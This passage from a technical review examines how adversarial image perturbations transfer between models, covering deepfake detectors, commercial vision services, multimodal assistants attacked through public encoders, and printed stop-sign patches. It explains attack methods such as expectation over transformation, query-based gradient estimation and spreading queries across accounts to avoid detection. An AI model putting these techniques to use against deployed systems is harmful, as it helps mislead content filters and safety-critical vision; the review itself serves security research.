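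Even surrogates with the same backbone can differ in how well their perturbations transfer. Perturbations made on RetinaNet with ResNet-50 did more damage to all nine other models than those made on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, and they cut the Swin-based Faster R-CNN's score to 11.5. An attacker who used only Faster R-CNN as the surrogate would overestimate the Swin-based detector's resistance.

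Even the least affected model in the table loses nearly half its mAP, a far larger effect than Xie and colleagues found across backbones. The 16/255 budget is probably a major reason, though the models, images and attack also differ. Chen and colleagues' comparison has no random-noise control, so noise alone could cause some of the loss. It probably doesn't cause much, since random noise of 8/255 had little effect on the detection transformers in Jayasundara and colleagues' test.

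Jayasundara and colleagues also report transfer in both directions between DETR-R50 and its descendant DINO-R50, two detection transformers with ResNet-50 backbones. They cite earlier work by Nazeri and colleagues in which perturbations transferred easily among versions of DETR but much less easily to convolutional detectors such as Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN often has a ResNet backbone too. If it did in that experiment, a shared backbone was not enough for easy transfer, and how the model uses the backbone's features must also matter.

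### Why an average can hide a vulnerable pair

Models that share a backbone design often start from the same pretrained weights, so the experiments on object detectors don't show whether the shared design or the shared weights help a perturbation transfer. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separate the two effects in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* Deepfake detectors are classifiers that label a picture of a face as real or manipulated and, unlike object detectors, don't locate anything. Mamede and colleagues trained 60, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated faces.

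They computed perturbations for 2,000 manipulated images on each of the 60 models, with a budget of 8/255, and tested them on the other 59. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each of two attacks. One attack was a version of AutoAttack, the standard test in RobustBench. The other, CW-EOT, is based on Carlini and Wagner's loss and averages over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise when computing the perturbation. On average, both attacks fooled the surrogates used to compute the perturbations more than 99% of the time.

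Mamede and colleagues then compared pairs that share one property with pairs that do not, holding the other measured properties fixed. The figures are the increases in success rate, in percentage points, when a pair shares the property.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Set of manipulated faces | 3.19 | 19.03 |
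| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The backbone matters most for the transfer of AutoAttack perturbations, but pretraining and training images matter more for CW-EOT. The CW-EOT perturbations also transferred better overall. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' benchmark, in which image transformations improved transfer, though the two attacks differ in other ways. So a company that designs its own backbone may still be vulnerable if it pretrains on the same public data as others.

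The average success rate over all pairs was only 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. Such an average can be low even when every image is vulnerable to some surrogate. If ten surrogates each fool the target on a different tenth of the images, for example, the average is 10%. Mamede and colleagues also measured the share of images for which at least one perturbation fooled the target. With all 59 other models as surrogates and both attacks available, that share averaged 96.37%.

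The rate is still 64.48% in a stricter version that excludes surrogates with the target's backbone and those whose training data include the target's full set of manipulated faces. For most images, an outsider who knows neither the backbone nor the full training set could therefore have a perturbation that works, though one from a randomly chosen surrogate would usually fail.

That 64.48% is an upper bound, since it assumes the attacker can tell which perturbation will work. It also reflects many attempts, because the strict rules still allow 60 to 80 altered versions of each image. If each of 60 versions had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would work about 95% of the time. The measured rate is lower, which suggests that the same images tend to resist perturbations from many surrogates. An attacker who can submit images and see the labels could search through the versions,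 but one who gets a single try should expect a success rate closer to the average.

The targets were not especially good classifiers either, with an average area under the ROC curve of 75.3% on a mixed set of manipulations, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on one kind of manipulation did much better on that kind. The success rates exclude images that the target already misclassified, but a classifier that only just gets an image right may be easy to fool. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the variation between pairs could be due to chance.

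### Unusual poses

Some changes found without computing a gradient carry over from a classifier to an object detector. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses computer renderings of familiar objects such as a school bus, a park bench and an umbrella. A program turned and moved each object at random until the classifier Inception-v3 gave a wrong label with at least 90% confidence. The change is plainly visible, as a bus may lie on its roof or fill most of the frame.

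Alcorn and colleagues tested other classifiers on the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified. The median error rate was 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50. The AlexNet result is weak evidence of transfer because AlexNet also misclassified a median of 99.67% of random poses. Selecting poses that fooled Inception-v3 hardly changed AlexNet's error rate. These classifiers fail on most orientations of most objects, so they can fail on the same ones without sharing any specific weakness.

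Alcorn and colleagues tested the object detector YOLOv3 with a more informative control. They used 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognizes well in normal views, with 1,350 poses of each that Inception-v3 had misclassified. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of these poses, but on only about 19% of poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence. The poses that the classifier misclassified are therefore much harder for the detector too, even though the two models were trained on different datasets for different tasks.

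Rates for individual objects varied widely around this average. YOLOv3 recognized the school bus in only 0.3% of the misclassified poses and the moving van in 1.1%, but jeans (as a person) in 69.9% and the umbrella in 67.2%. A round or loosely shaped object may look much the same from many angles, whereas an overturned bus looks little like the buses in ordinary photographs.

Alcorn and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The training photographs may contain few unusual poses, or the models may easily fail on small departures from poses they can recognize. Neither explanation depends on the exact pixel values or on the backbone, since an upside-down bus stays upside down when the picture is resized or the box is drawn a few pixels to one side. The 75.5% is therefore poor evidence about imperceptible perturbations, but it does count against the idea that object detectors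 are protected simply because their task differs from that of classifiers.

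## Tests on commercial image services and multimodal models

When researchers test a perturbation made for one published model on another, they can inspect the second model to find out why the attack worked or failed. A commercial image service returns only an answer, so neither attackers nor researchers can see how the service produced it.

### What a hidden system withholds

Companies usually keep their models' weights, preprocessing, training data and full label lists private. Each missing detail makes a surrogate model less reliable for predicting how the target model will respond to an altered image.

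A service may resize, crop or compress a picture before the model receives it, which can spoil a perturbation tuned to exact pixel positions. Attackers prepare for this by computing the perturbation on randomly scaled, rotated and shifted copies. When Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) removed this step from UnivIntruder, their attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, its targeted success against four kinds of ImageNet classifier fell from 63–85% to 0.4–11.5%. The random copies also stop the perturbation from fitting one surrogate too closely, so preprocessing explains only part of that drop.

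Transfer depends heavily on the training data. In most laboratory experiments, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same photographs. Xu and colleagues tested an earlier attack called FFT on seven families of ImageNet classifiers. On average, it produced the chosen label 65.3% of the time with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and 11.2% with CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with captions from the web. Against seven commercial services and models, whose training data are unknown outside the companies, FFT succeeded between 7% and 23% of the time.

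When the label set is unknown, an attack is harder to target and its success is harder to measure. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, sent Amazon's image service a handwritten zero, and it returned "text", "number" and "symbol", but not "zero". For a photograph of a baseball, it returned "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. A perturbation that changed "baseball" to "tennis ball" could leave the top two labels unchanged, and the experimenter would have to decide whether that counts as a success.

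### Cloud services in 2022

Mao and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, on the cloud services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. They used 200 starting images for each of two tasks, recognizing objects and classifying the gender of faces. They tried 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack, and the attacks performed poorly on average.

Several laboratory findings did not hold on commercial cloud services. No surrogate architecture was best overall, although earlier work had favoured VGG. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates transfer better, but on the cloud services a surrogate of medium depth could transfer better than both shallower and deeper ones. The results disagree partly because the two studies define complexity differently. Mao and colleagues measured it by the number of layers and weights, whereas Demontis and colleagues measured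 it by how irregular the loss is and how large its gradients are.

One laboratory finding that did hold was that attacks taking a single gradient step transferred better than those taking many. A single step changes almost every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, while repeated steps often change pixels by less. This may partly explain the result, because the Euclidean size of the change predicted transfer much better than the largest change to any pixel did.

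The poor average reflects the attacks as much as the services. All nine attacks in the study were standard white-box methods or close variants, and none used momentum or the random image transformations that work well in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Targeted attacks have also improved a lot. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) built one around random changes of scale. It averaged 83.0% targeted success on laboratory models at 16/255, and they report that it also transfers to commercial services.

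### Attacks that learn from the answers

An attacker who can send many images to a service doesn't need a surrogate. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the results:

g ≈ [ J(x + σu) − J(x − σu) ] / 2σ · u

Here J is a loss computed from the returned scores, and σ is the size of the test change. A single estimate is very poor, so the attacker averages many.

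Estimating a gradient from queries is difficult because images have so many dimensions. Testing each of the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image separately would take about 300,000 queries to estimate one gradient. An attacker can instead change all the values at once along random directions, but with n directions in d dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about √(n/d) when n is much smaller than d. A thousand directions, which require 2,000 queries, give a cosine of about 0.08. By Demontis and colleagues' formula, a step along that estimate raises the loss by about 8% as much as a white-box step of the same length.

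By the same arithmetic, a surrogate is useful even when it isn't good enough by itself. If its gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the target's, it provides as much information as testing about 1,500 random directions, without using any queries. Xu and colleagues found that starting from UnivIntruder's perturbation cut the queries needed by existing attacks by nearly 80%.

If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the wanted label, such as a photograph of a hen, and blend it towards the original picture of a monkey until the label switches from "hen" to "monkey". Each query at the midpoint halves the range in which the switch could lie, so ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the distance. Near the switch, even small random changes can affect the label, and the attacker can use the results to work out which way the boundary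 between the two labels slopes. The attacker then moves along the boundary to a point nearer the monkey picture and repeats the process until the remaining difference is small.

Each answer in this search contains very little information, so the attack needs many queries. Xu and colleagues put the number at 5,000 to 50,000 for targeted attacks, and cite a recent method that succeeded 36% to 48% of the time on ImageNet with 5,000 queries.

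Query counts for attacks on classifiers are a poor guide to attacks on object detectors. A detector that returns a score for every box gives the attacker more information per query, since the attacker can try to lower the total score of all the boxes on a car. But non-maximum suppression removes some boxes from the output, so the attacker may use many queries to lower one box's score, only for a hidden box to take its place. A service that reports boxes and labels without scores would be even harder to attack, because the attacker would learn nothing until a box moved, changed its label or vanished.

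Usage limits can make attacks that rely on many queries impractical. An attack that needs 10,000 queries takes almost three hours at one query per second, and ten days if the service allows 1,000 a day. The uploaded images are also nearly identical, so a company that compares new uploads with recent ones has a fair chance of noticing the attack, unless the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts. A transfer attack avoids both obstacles because it may upload only one image.

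### Multimodal models since 2025

The newer transfer attacks aim at multimodal models, which answer in sentences and have no fixed list of labels. Such a model usually contains an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that the language model can use. Public encoders such as CLIP summarize a picture as a list of numbers called an embedding, and pictures with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. The attacker chooses a second picture as the target and looks for the perturbation that maximizes

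cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) ), with no value of δ larger than ε

where f is the public encoder and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. If the hidden model organizes pictures in a similar way, it should describe the target picture when given the perturbed one.

Early versions of these attacks rarely worked on commercial systems. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 22% success rate for an attack on Google's Bard in 2023. The paper's own attack, M-Attack, uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates for the commercial models and compares a different random crop of the perturbed image with the target image at each step. A version that compared whole images brought the embeddings closest together on the surrogates but had the lowest success rate on commercial models, because it overfitted to the surrogates.

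In a test on 100 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, M-Attack made GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 describe the target picture 95% of the time, and the reasoning model o1 94% of the time. It succeeded much less often on Anthropic's models, at 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

UnivIntruder is a stricter test of transfer in one respect, because it adds the same fixed pattern to every image. Xu and colleagues used CLIP to compute a pattern that would make any picture look like a hen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named only the hen in 52% of cases and both the hen and the real subject in another 28%, for a reported success rate of 80%. Four earlier attacks succeeded in 4% to 9% of cases on the same model. GPT-4o named only the hen in 16% of cases and both in 38%. In another 24% it described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer, which Xu and colleagues count as detection, not success.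 They say they tested 100 images, but every percentage they give for these language models' answers is an even number, which would be unlikely with 100 images but expected with 50.

Xu and colleagues also tested four image search services. They report that Google, Taobao and JD use object detection to find the item in the picture, while Baidu classifies the whole image. The attack succeeded 84% of the time on Baidu, 79% on JD, 68% on Taobao and 53% on Google. This order fits the idea that detection helps resist the attack, but only Baidu lacks it, so many other differences between the services could explain the result. The definition of success was also generous, since it included results that only resembled a hen or belonged to a similar category. Still, even a 53% success rate is hard to reconcile with a general rule that classifier-style perturbations fail on systems that contain an object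 detector.

M-Attack-V2, which Zhao and colleagues first posted in February 2026, starts from a weakness in M-Attack. Two random crops of the same image can share most of their pixels and still give gradients that are almost perpendicular, because a vision transformer cuts each crop into a fixed grid of patches and a small shift changes what falls into every patch. M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients of K crops before each step. If the part of the gradient peculiar to one crop has variance σ², and these parts have an average correlation of ρ between crops, the variance of the average is at most

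σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With a correlation of 0.05, for example, ten crops reduce the variance to at most about 15% of its original value, and a hundred reduce it to about 6%. Adding more crops can't remove the variance they share. The gains were also modest in the experiments, where success on GPT-6 Astra rose from 62% with five crops to 70% with forty.

A revision of the paper covers models released up to September 2026. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding a small open multimodal model and another public encoder to the surrogates raised these rates to 73%, 75% and 99%.

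The most recent attack, VISTA, puts more of the allowed change into the parts of the picture that most affect a multimodal model's answers. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) finds these parts by covering small squares of the picture with grey and asking a model what the picture shows. One version asks Qwen3-VL, an open model, and never queries the target while making the image. It succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other version queries the target itself 121 times per image, which raised the success rates by only four to six percentage points. With 100 images per model, differences that small could be due to chance.

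VISTA improved on the older M-Attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not against GPT-5, where VISTA scored 93% and M-Attack scored 96% in the same test. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, M-Attack scored only 9%, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 54–73% for VISTA and 5–16% for M-Attack.

Because all three teams ran M-Attack at 16/255, its results can be set side by side across several generations of models.

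| Company | Li and colleagues | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 95%, GPT-4.5 95%, o1 94% | GPT-5 96% | GPT-6 Astra 40%, GPT-6.1 Sol 40% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 78% | Gemini 3.5 Flash 81% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 86–87% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 9% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 85% |

The teams used different judges and image pairs, so differences of a few points mean little. But OpenAI's models went from easiest to hardest to fool, and Anthropic's newest model is now about as easy to fool as Google's. Claims about whether closed models resist transferred perturbations can therefore go out of date with a single release.

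Keeping weights secret did not obviously help either. The version of VISTA that never queries its target had an average success rate of 69.4% on five open multimodal models, lower than on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The attack did not use the open models' weights, so the comparison measures how well its perturbations carry over to open and closed models.

### What counts as a success

In these studies, the target model describes both the perturbed image and the target picture, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack usually counts as a success if the score is at least 0.3, so a success rate of 93% does not show that the model nearly always describes the target picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report how the success rate of the version of VISTA that queries its target changes as this threshold rises.

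| Target | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

Keyword counts support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues gave each target picture several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's descriptions of M-Attack's images contained all the keywords only 13% of the time, although the attack's success rate on that model was 95%. On GPT-5, M-Attack and VISTA without target queries had nearly the same success rate, but M-Attack got at least two of three keywords into the description 63% of the time and VISTA only 35%.

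However, a typical failed attack doesn't seem to reach the low threshold of 0.3 by chance, since AttackVLM, an older attack, had success rates between 0% and 4% on the commercial models in these studies. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also asked three people to judge 300 of VISTA's results without seeing the automatic scores. The majority counted 77.7% as successes, compared with 79.3% for the language model. The reported success rates therefore probably reflect how often the answer moves towards the target, but they don't mean that the model was completely deceived. A partial shift could be enough to mislead a content filter but not to plant a specific false claim in a caption.

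The sample is small in every case. With 100 image pairs, a measured rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. In Zhao and colleagues' paper, M-Attack-V2 has a success rate on GPT-6 Astra of 60% in the main comparison, 68% in a test of the attack's components and 69% in a test of step sizes, apparently with the same settings. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the targets. This is not ideal, but the human check of VISTA suggests that automatic judging is not a large source of error.

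The perturbation budget matters more. All the headline rates are for 16/255, where participants in Zhao and colleagues' own study recognized 42% of the altered images. At 8/255, M-Attack succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o, but only 46% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 4/255, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%. M-Attack-V2 does better at 8/255, with 44–51% on the GPT-6 models and 98% on Grok 4.7, but at 4/255 no attack in that study exceeded 20% on the GPT-6 models. White-box attacks on ordinary classifiers need changes of only 1/255 or 2/255. If "imperceptible" means changes that small, transfer to the best-defended commercial models still looks poor.

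VISTA's results at small perturbation budgets need checking before anyone relies on them. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report success rates of 26%, 11% and 1% at 4/255 on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 82% and 46% at 8/255 on the first two. Li and colleagues had already published the same rates for M-Attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of the keyword rates also matches. A mistake in compiling the table seems more likely than a coincidence.

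The claim that an attack never queried its target is also somewhat ambiguous. Liu, Peng and colleagues object that many supposedly blind attacks were designed using feedback from the models they are meant to fool. VISTA has a setting that controls how narrowly it concentrates the perturbation. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried seven ranges for this setting on the three commercial models and kept the one with the best results. Success on GPT-5 varied from 57% to 97% across the seven ranges. An attacker facing an unfamiliar system would have to guess the setting or make test queries, and should expect a success rate somewhat below the published one. The test of M-Attack-V2 was fairer, because Zhao and colleagues chose its surrogates using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 and then tested the attack on newer models.

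### Whether similar image encoders are the reason

The usual explanation for these results is that commercial models process images with encoders much like the public ones. Li and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for this. They found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were about as easy to fool as their ordinary counterparts. Attacks succeeded 94% of the time on o1 and 95% on GPT-4o, and 35% and 37% on the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They suggest that each pair shares its visual components and that reasoning in text can't correct the encoder's errors. When Zhao and colleagues attacked o3, a later reasoning model, it sometimes detected odd visual artefacts but still described the target.

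Changing the surrogate provides better evidence. Public encoders divide images into patches of different sizes. Zhao and colleagues computed perturbations on pairs of encoders with the same patch size and tested them on Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning. Perturbations from a CLIP pair with 32-pixel patches succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 16% for a pair with 16-pixel patches and 5% and 6% for two pairs with 14-pixel patches. On GPT-4o, the 32-pixel pair did worst, at 79%, while the others reached 91–96%. Claude's apparent resistance to M-Attack was therefore partly due to a poor match with the surrogates, two of which used patches smaller than 32 pixels. In Mamede and colleagues' experiment, too, a few surrogates worked very well despite a low average.

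The experiment can't establish that Claude 3.7 used 32-pixel patches, because the encoders also differ in size and training data, and Anthropic's preprocessing might rescale the image before it reaches the encoder.

VISTA's results on Claude Sonnet 4.6 complicate the explanation. VISTA gives more weight to surrogates with 32-pixel patches. Before other adjustments, one with 14-pixel patches gets only about a quarter as much. Removing the whole weighting scheme lowered the success rate from 70% to 56%, while removing the map of important regions lowered it to 19%. If both results hold up, where attackers place the changes can matter more than which surrogates they use.

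Models can also have similar encoders without one being copied from another. Liu, Peng and colleagues point out that well-trained models in the same field tend to develop similar internal features because they learn from similar data. Nearly all of them are also trained on randomly resized pictures, which teaches them to recognize things at any scale. A perturbation that works at many scales exploits this shared ability, whatever the architecture.

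Another possibility is that the perturbations contain a faint picture of the target. Li and colleagues found that failed attacks produced almost uniform noise, while M-Attack's perturbations had recognizable detail when amplified. GPT-4o's descriptions of a transparent hen over the real subject fit this explanation well. If so, the encoder is partly detecting something that is in the image but too faint for most people to notice, and a more sensitive encoder might be easier to fool in this way.

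If success depends on the match between encoders, the drop from 96% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra may mean that OpenAI changed its encoder, and a better-matched surrogate should bring the rate back up. If OpenAI has instead trained the model to ignore faint overlays, better surrogates should help much less. M-Attack-V2 reached 73% on GPT-6 Astra with two more surrogates, which slightly favours the first explanation, but only OpenAI knows what changed.

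## Experiments with printed signs, stickers and patches

Someone who uploads an image to a commercial service can set every pixel value, but when someone sticks a printed pattern on a road sign, the pixel values that reach the model depend on the printer, light, camera and distance as well as the colours they chose. Small perturbations mostly fail under these conditions, so researchers who attack through a camera have turned to visible patterns. Their success with these patterns is not evidence that imperceptible changes would work in the same way.

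### What printing and photographing do to a small change

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used the weights of Inception v3 to perturb ImageNet photographs. They printed the perturbed images on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone, and ran the photos through the same classifier. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after printing and photographing. The table gives this rate in percent for randomly chosen photographs, 102 per test.

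| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 61.1 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 12.5 |
| Repeated steps | 71.7 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 40.4 |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 82.1 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 72.2 |

A change of 2/255 is enough to fool an ordinary classifier on a digital file, but most changes of that size stopped working once the image was printed and photographed. In the one-step test at 2/255, Inception v3 correctly labelled 65.7% of the photographed originals and 54.5% of the photographed adversarial images, a gap of 11 points. At 16/255 the gap was 43 points. Some of the destruction rates are based on only a few dozen images, so small differences between them mean little.

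The simplest attack survived best, probably because repeated steps fit the perturbation closely to exact pixel values. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only images whose digital versions fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate for the repeated-step attack at 16/255 rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. The images that cause the most confident digital errors may therefore be the most fragile.

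They also simulated parts of the process separately. Changing brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the perturbations from the two untargeted attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of those made with repeated steps. This makes sense because a print that comes out 10 units too red shifts all its pixels together and mostly preserves the differences between neighbours, whereas blur averages neighbours and removes those differences.

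Distance weakens a perturbation much as blur does. Suppose a sign is 200 pixels wide in a photograph taken from 5 metres and 50 pixels wide in one taken from 20 metres. Each pixel in the distant photograph averages a 4-by-4 block of pixels from the near one. If the perturbation randomly raises or lowers each of those 16 values by 8 units, their average typically changes by only 2 units, which ordinary camera noise can hide. A pattern of blotches several pixels wide keeps more of its strength but is also easier for people to see.

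The test by Kurakin and colleagues also favored the attacker. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten every photograph and crop it to the original size, and the phone pointed almost straight at the page. A camera on a moving car has neither advantage. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add that an attacker can't change the background behind a sign, and that the change can't be too faint for a camera to register.

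### Expectation over transformation

An attacker who expects these distortions can include them in the computation. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. It looks for the altered image x′ that maximizes an average over many views:

E over t ∼ T of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

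Here x is the original image, y is the label the attacker wants, and t is one transformation, such as a 10-degree rotation in slightly darker light. T is the distribution from which the attack draws transformations, and E is the average over it. d is the distance between the original and altered images after the same transformation, measured in a colour space where equal distances look like roughly equal differences to people. The constant λ sets how heavily the attack penalizes visible differences.

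At each step, the attack draws a random batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and takes a step along the average. A change that helps from one angle but hurts from others largely cancels out. The method extends to solid objects because, for a fixed pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of the object's surface colours plus a constant, so the attacker can compute gradients for those colours.

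Athalye and colleagues first attacked 1,000 flat images and tested them under random changes in size, position, brightness and noise, and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. On average, Inception v3 gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of the transformed views. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make the model classify it as a rifle, and a baseball with one meant to make it classify the ball as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in 10. It had correctly classified prints without the patterns every time.

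Robustness to many views usually makes a perturbation more visible, for the same reason that suppressing many boxes can take a larger change than suppressing one: each view has its own gradient. Suppose the attacker wants one perturbation to work in n views whose gradients have equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is ρ. Under a fixed Euclidean budget, the effect in each view, as a share of what a perturbation made for that view alone would achieve, is at most

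√( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n )

With 25 views and perpendicular gradients (ρ = 0), the share is a fifth, so the perturbation must be five times as large to have the same effect, for example 10 units instead of 2. If the gradients partly align, the required size levels off as the attacker adds views. With ρ = 0.25, the share never falls below a half, so doubling the perturbation is enough for any number of views.

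Athalye and colleagues report that an adversarial image needs a smaller perturbation to keep working under rotation alone than under rotation, shifts and changes of size together, and that solid objects need larger changes than flat images. Their average colour distance per pixel was about 100 times larger for simulated 3D objects than for flat images, though the two figures measure rather different things. Some of their examples look identical to the originals and others are noticeably altered. Their definition of success allows visible changes as long as a person can still identify the object.

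The simulated views of the turtle also covered only a narrow range of distances. The object could turn any way, but the camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a change of a fifth. By comparison, a stop sign's apparent size grows eightfold as a car approaches it from 40 feet to 5 feet.

### The stop-sign dispute

In July 2017 a dispute began over whether printed patterns still work when the camera's distance and angle change. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such changes break the attack. They used the weights of the detector YOLO to perturb cropped photographs of 100 stop signs, printed them on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For an attack with repeated steps, the destruction rate (the share of successful attacks that failed once printed and photographed) rose from 32%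 at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

The raw detection rates are less impressive. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 29% of the perturbed signs and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 27% and 28%. It missed most signs at that distance even without an attack, so the experiment had little room to show an effect. Unlike EOT, the attacks also made no allowance for distance.

The same paper also reports an opposite result. Lu and colleagues made another set of perturbations on a traffic-sign classifier, with a single step of up to 51 units, which is plainly visible. These worked better from further away, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this was because the pattern was coarser. At 1.5 metres the detection rate was 7%, compared with 30% for unaltered signs. According to the paper, YOLO did all the scoring, so a perturbation made for a classifier appears to have also damaged a detector.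 With only 30 signs, however, the difference is about seven signs.

In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues argued that physical attacks were possible. Their method resembles EOT but averages over real photographs of signs, taken from various distances and angles, as well as simulated changes. A mask confines the pattern to the sign or to chosen parts of it. The method also penalizes colours that a printer can't produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, so the penalty is zero if the colour exactly matches one of them.

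"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" describes attacks on two road-sign classifiers, made with access to their weights. A poster resembling a faded stop sign made the first classifier report a 45 mph speed limit in every test, in still photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet away and in video filmed from a car moving at up to 20 mph. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign had the same effect in all the still photographs and 84.8% of the video frames. Stickers made for the second classifier worked in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames. The stickers are visible but imitate graffiti, so the attack relies on people ignoring them.

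A person had cropped each of these pictures to the sign before the classifier received it. In October 2017, Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos, uncropped. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they found altered signs about as often as real ones, and Faster R-CNN did better than YOLO on small, distant signs. Lu and colleagues ran no significance tests because they thought the result was so clear, and they give no frame counts.

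The October paper gives several structural reasons why detectors might resist such patterns, but the experiment can't distinguish these from a simpler explanation. The patterns had been computed for two small classifiers, and nobody had yet designed one to fool these detectors. Lu and colleagues claimed only that no one had shown a physical object that fools a detector, and they did not claim that detectors are immune.

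Eykholt and colleagues later tested their stickers with random crops that kept most of the sign. The first classifier chose the attacker's label in 70% of cases, down from 100%, and the second in 60%, down from 80%. Counting any wrong label, the first mislabeled the sign in 90% of cases and the second in 100%. Precise cropping had helped the attack, but it doesn't explain most of the success against classifiers.

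#### Attacks aimed at the detectors

In December 2017, three of the sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), produced the missing example themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They used Faster R-CNN to compute patterns from videos of a camera approaching stop signs. They took the highest stop-sign score among the detector's boxes in each training frame, then adjusted the patterns to lower the average of these scores over all the frames. They describe the results as the first adversarial examples to fool detectors, although Xie and colleagues had already fooled detectors with digital images that year.

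A tiny change was enough to fool the detector on a single image, but a pattern that worked across many frames had to alter the sign drastically, even when the team added a penalty for departing from the sign's normal appearance. The team then printed three of these patterns, stuck them to a real sign and drove past it. The table gives the percentage of frames in which Faster R-CNN found the sign.

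| Pattern | Added to video digitally | Printed | Ordinary sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, large change | 0.9 | 65.4 | 58.3 |
| 2, large change | 9.1 | 42.8 | 48.4 |
| 3, extreme change | 2.5 | 37.3 | 73.7 |

All three patterns worked almost perfectly when added digitally, but only the most extreme one had a clear effect in print. The patterned sign was 30 inches across and the ordinary one 20, which should make the patterned sign easier to detect, so the comparison slightly understates the attacks' effect.

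A test of simple defences supports the link between visibility and robustness. Lu and colleagues halved the resolution of each altered image and then restored its original size. Faster R-CNN had missed the sign in all ten images with tiny changes, but it found the sign in all ten after resizing. For the digital patterns that worked across many views, resizing raised detections only from 12 to 27 out of 260. The tiny changes also failed to fool YOLO, while the large digital patterns fooled it about half the time. The team suggests that tiny changes work by adding up many small numerical effects, which resizing disturbs, while large patterns contain something the detector recognizes.

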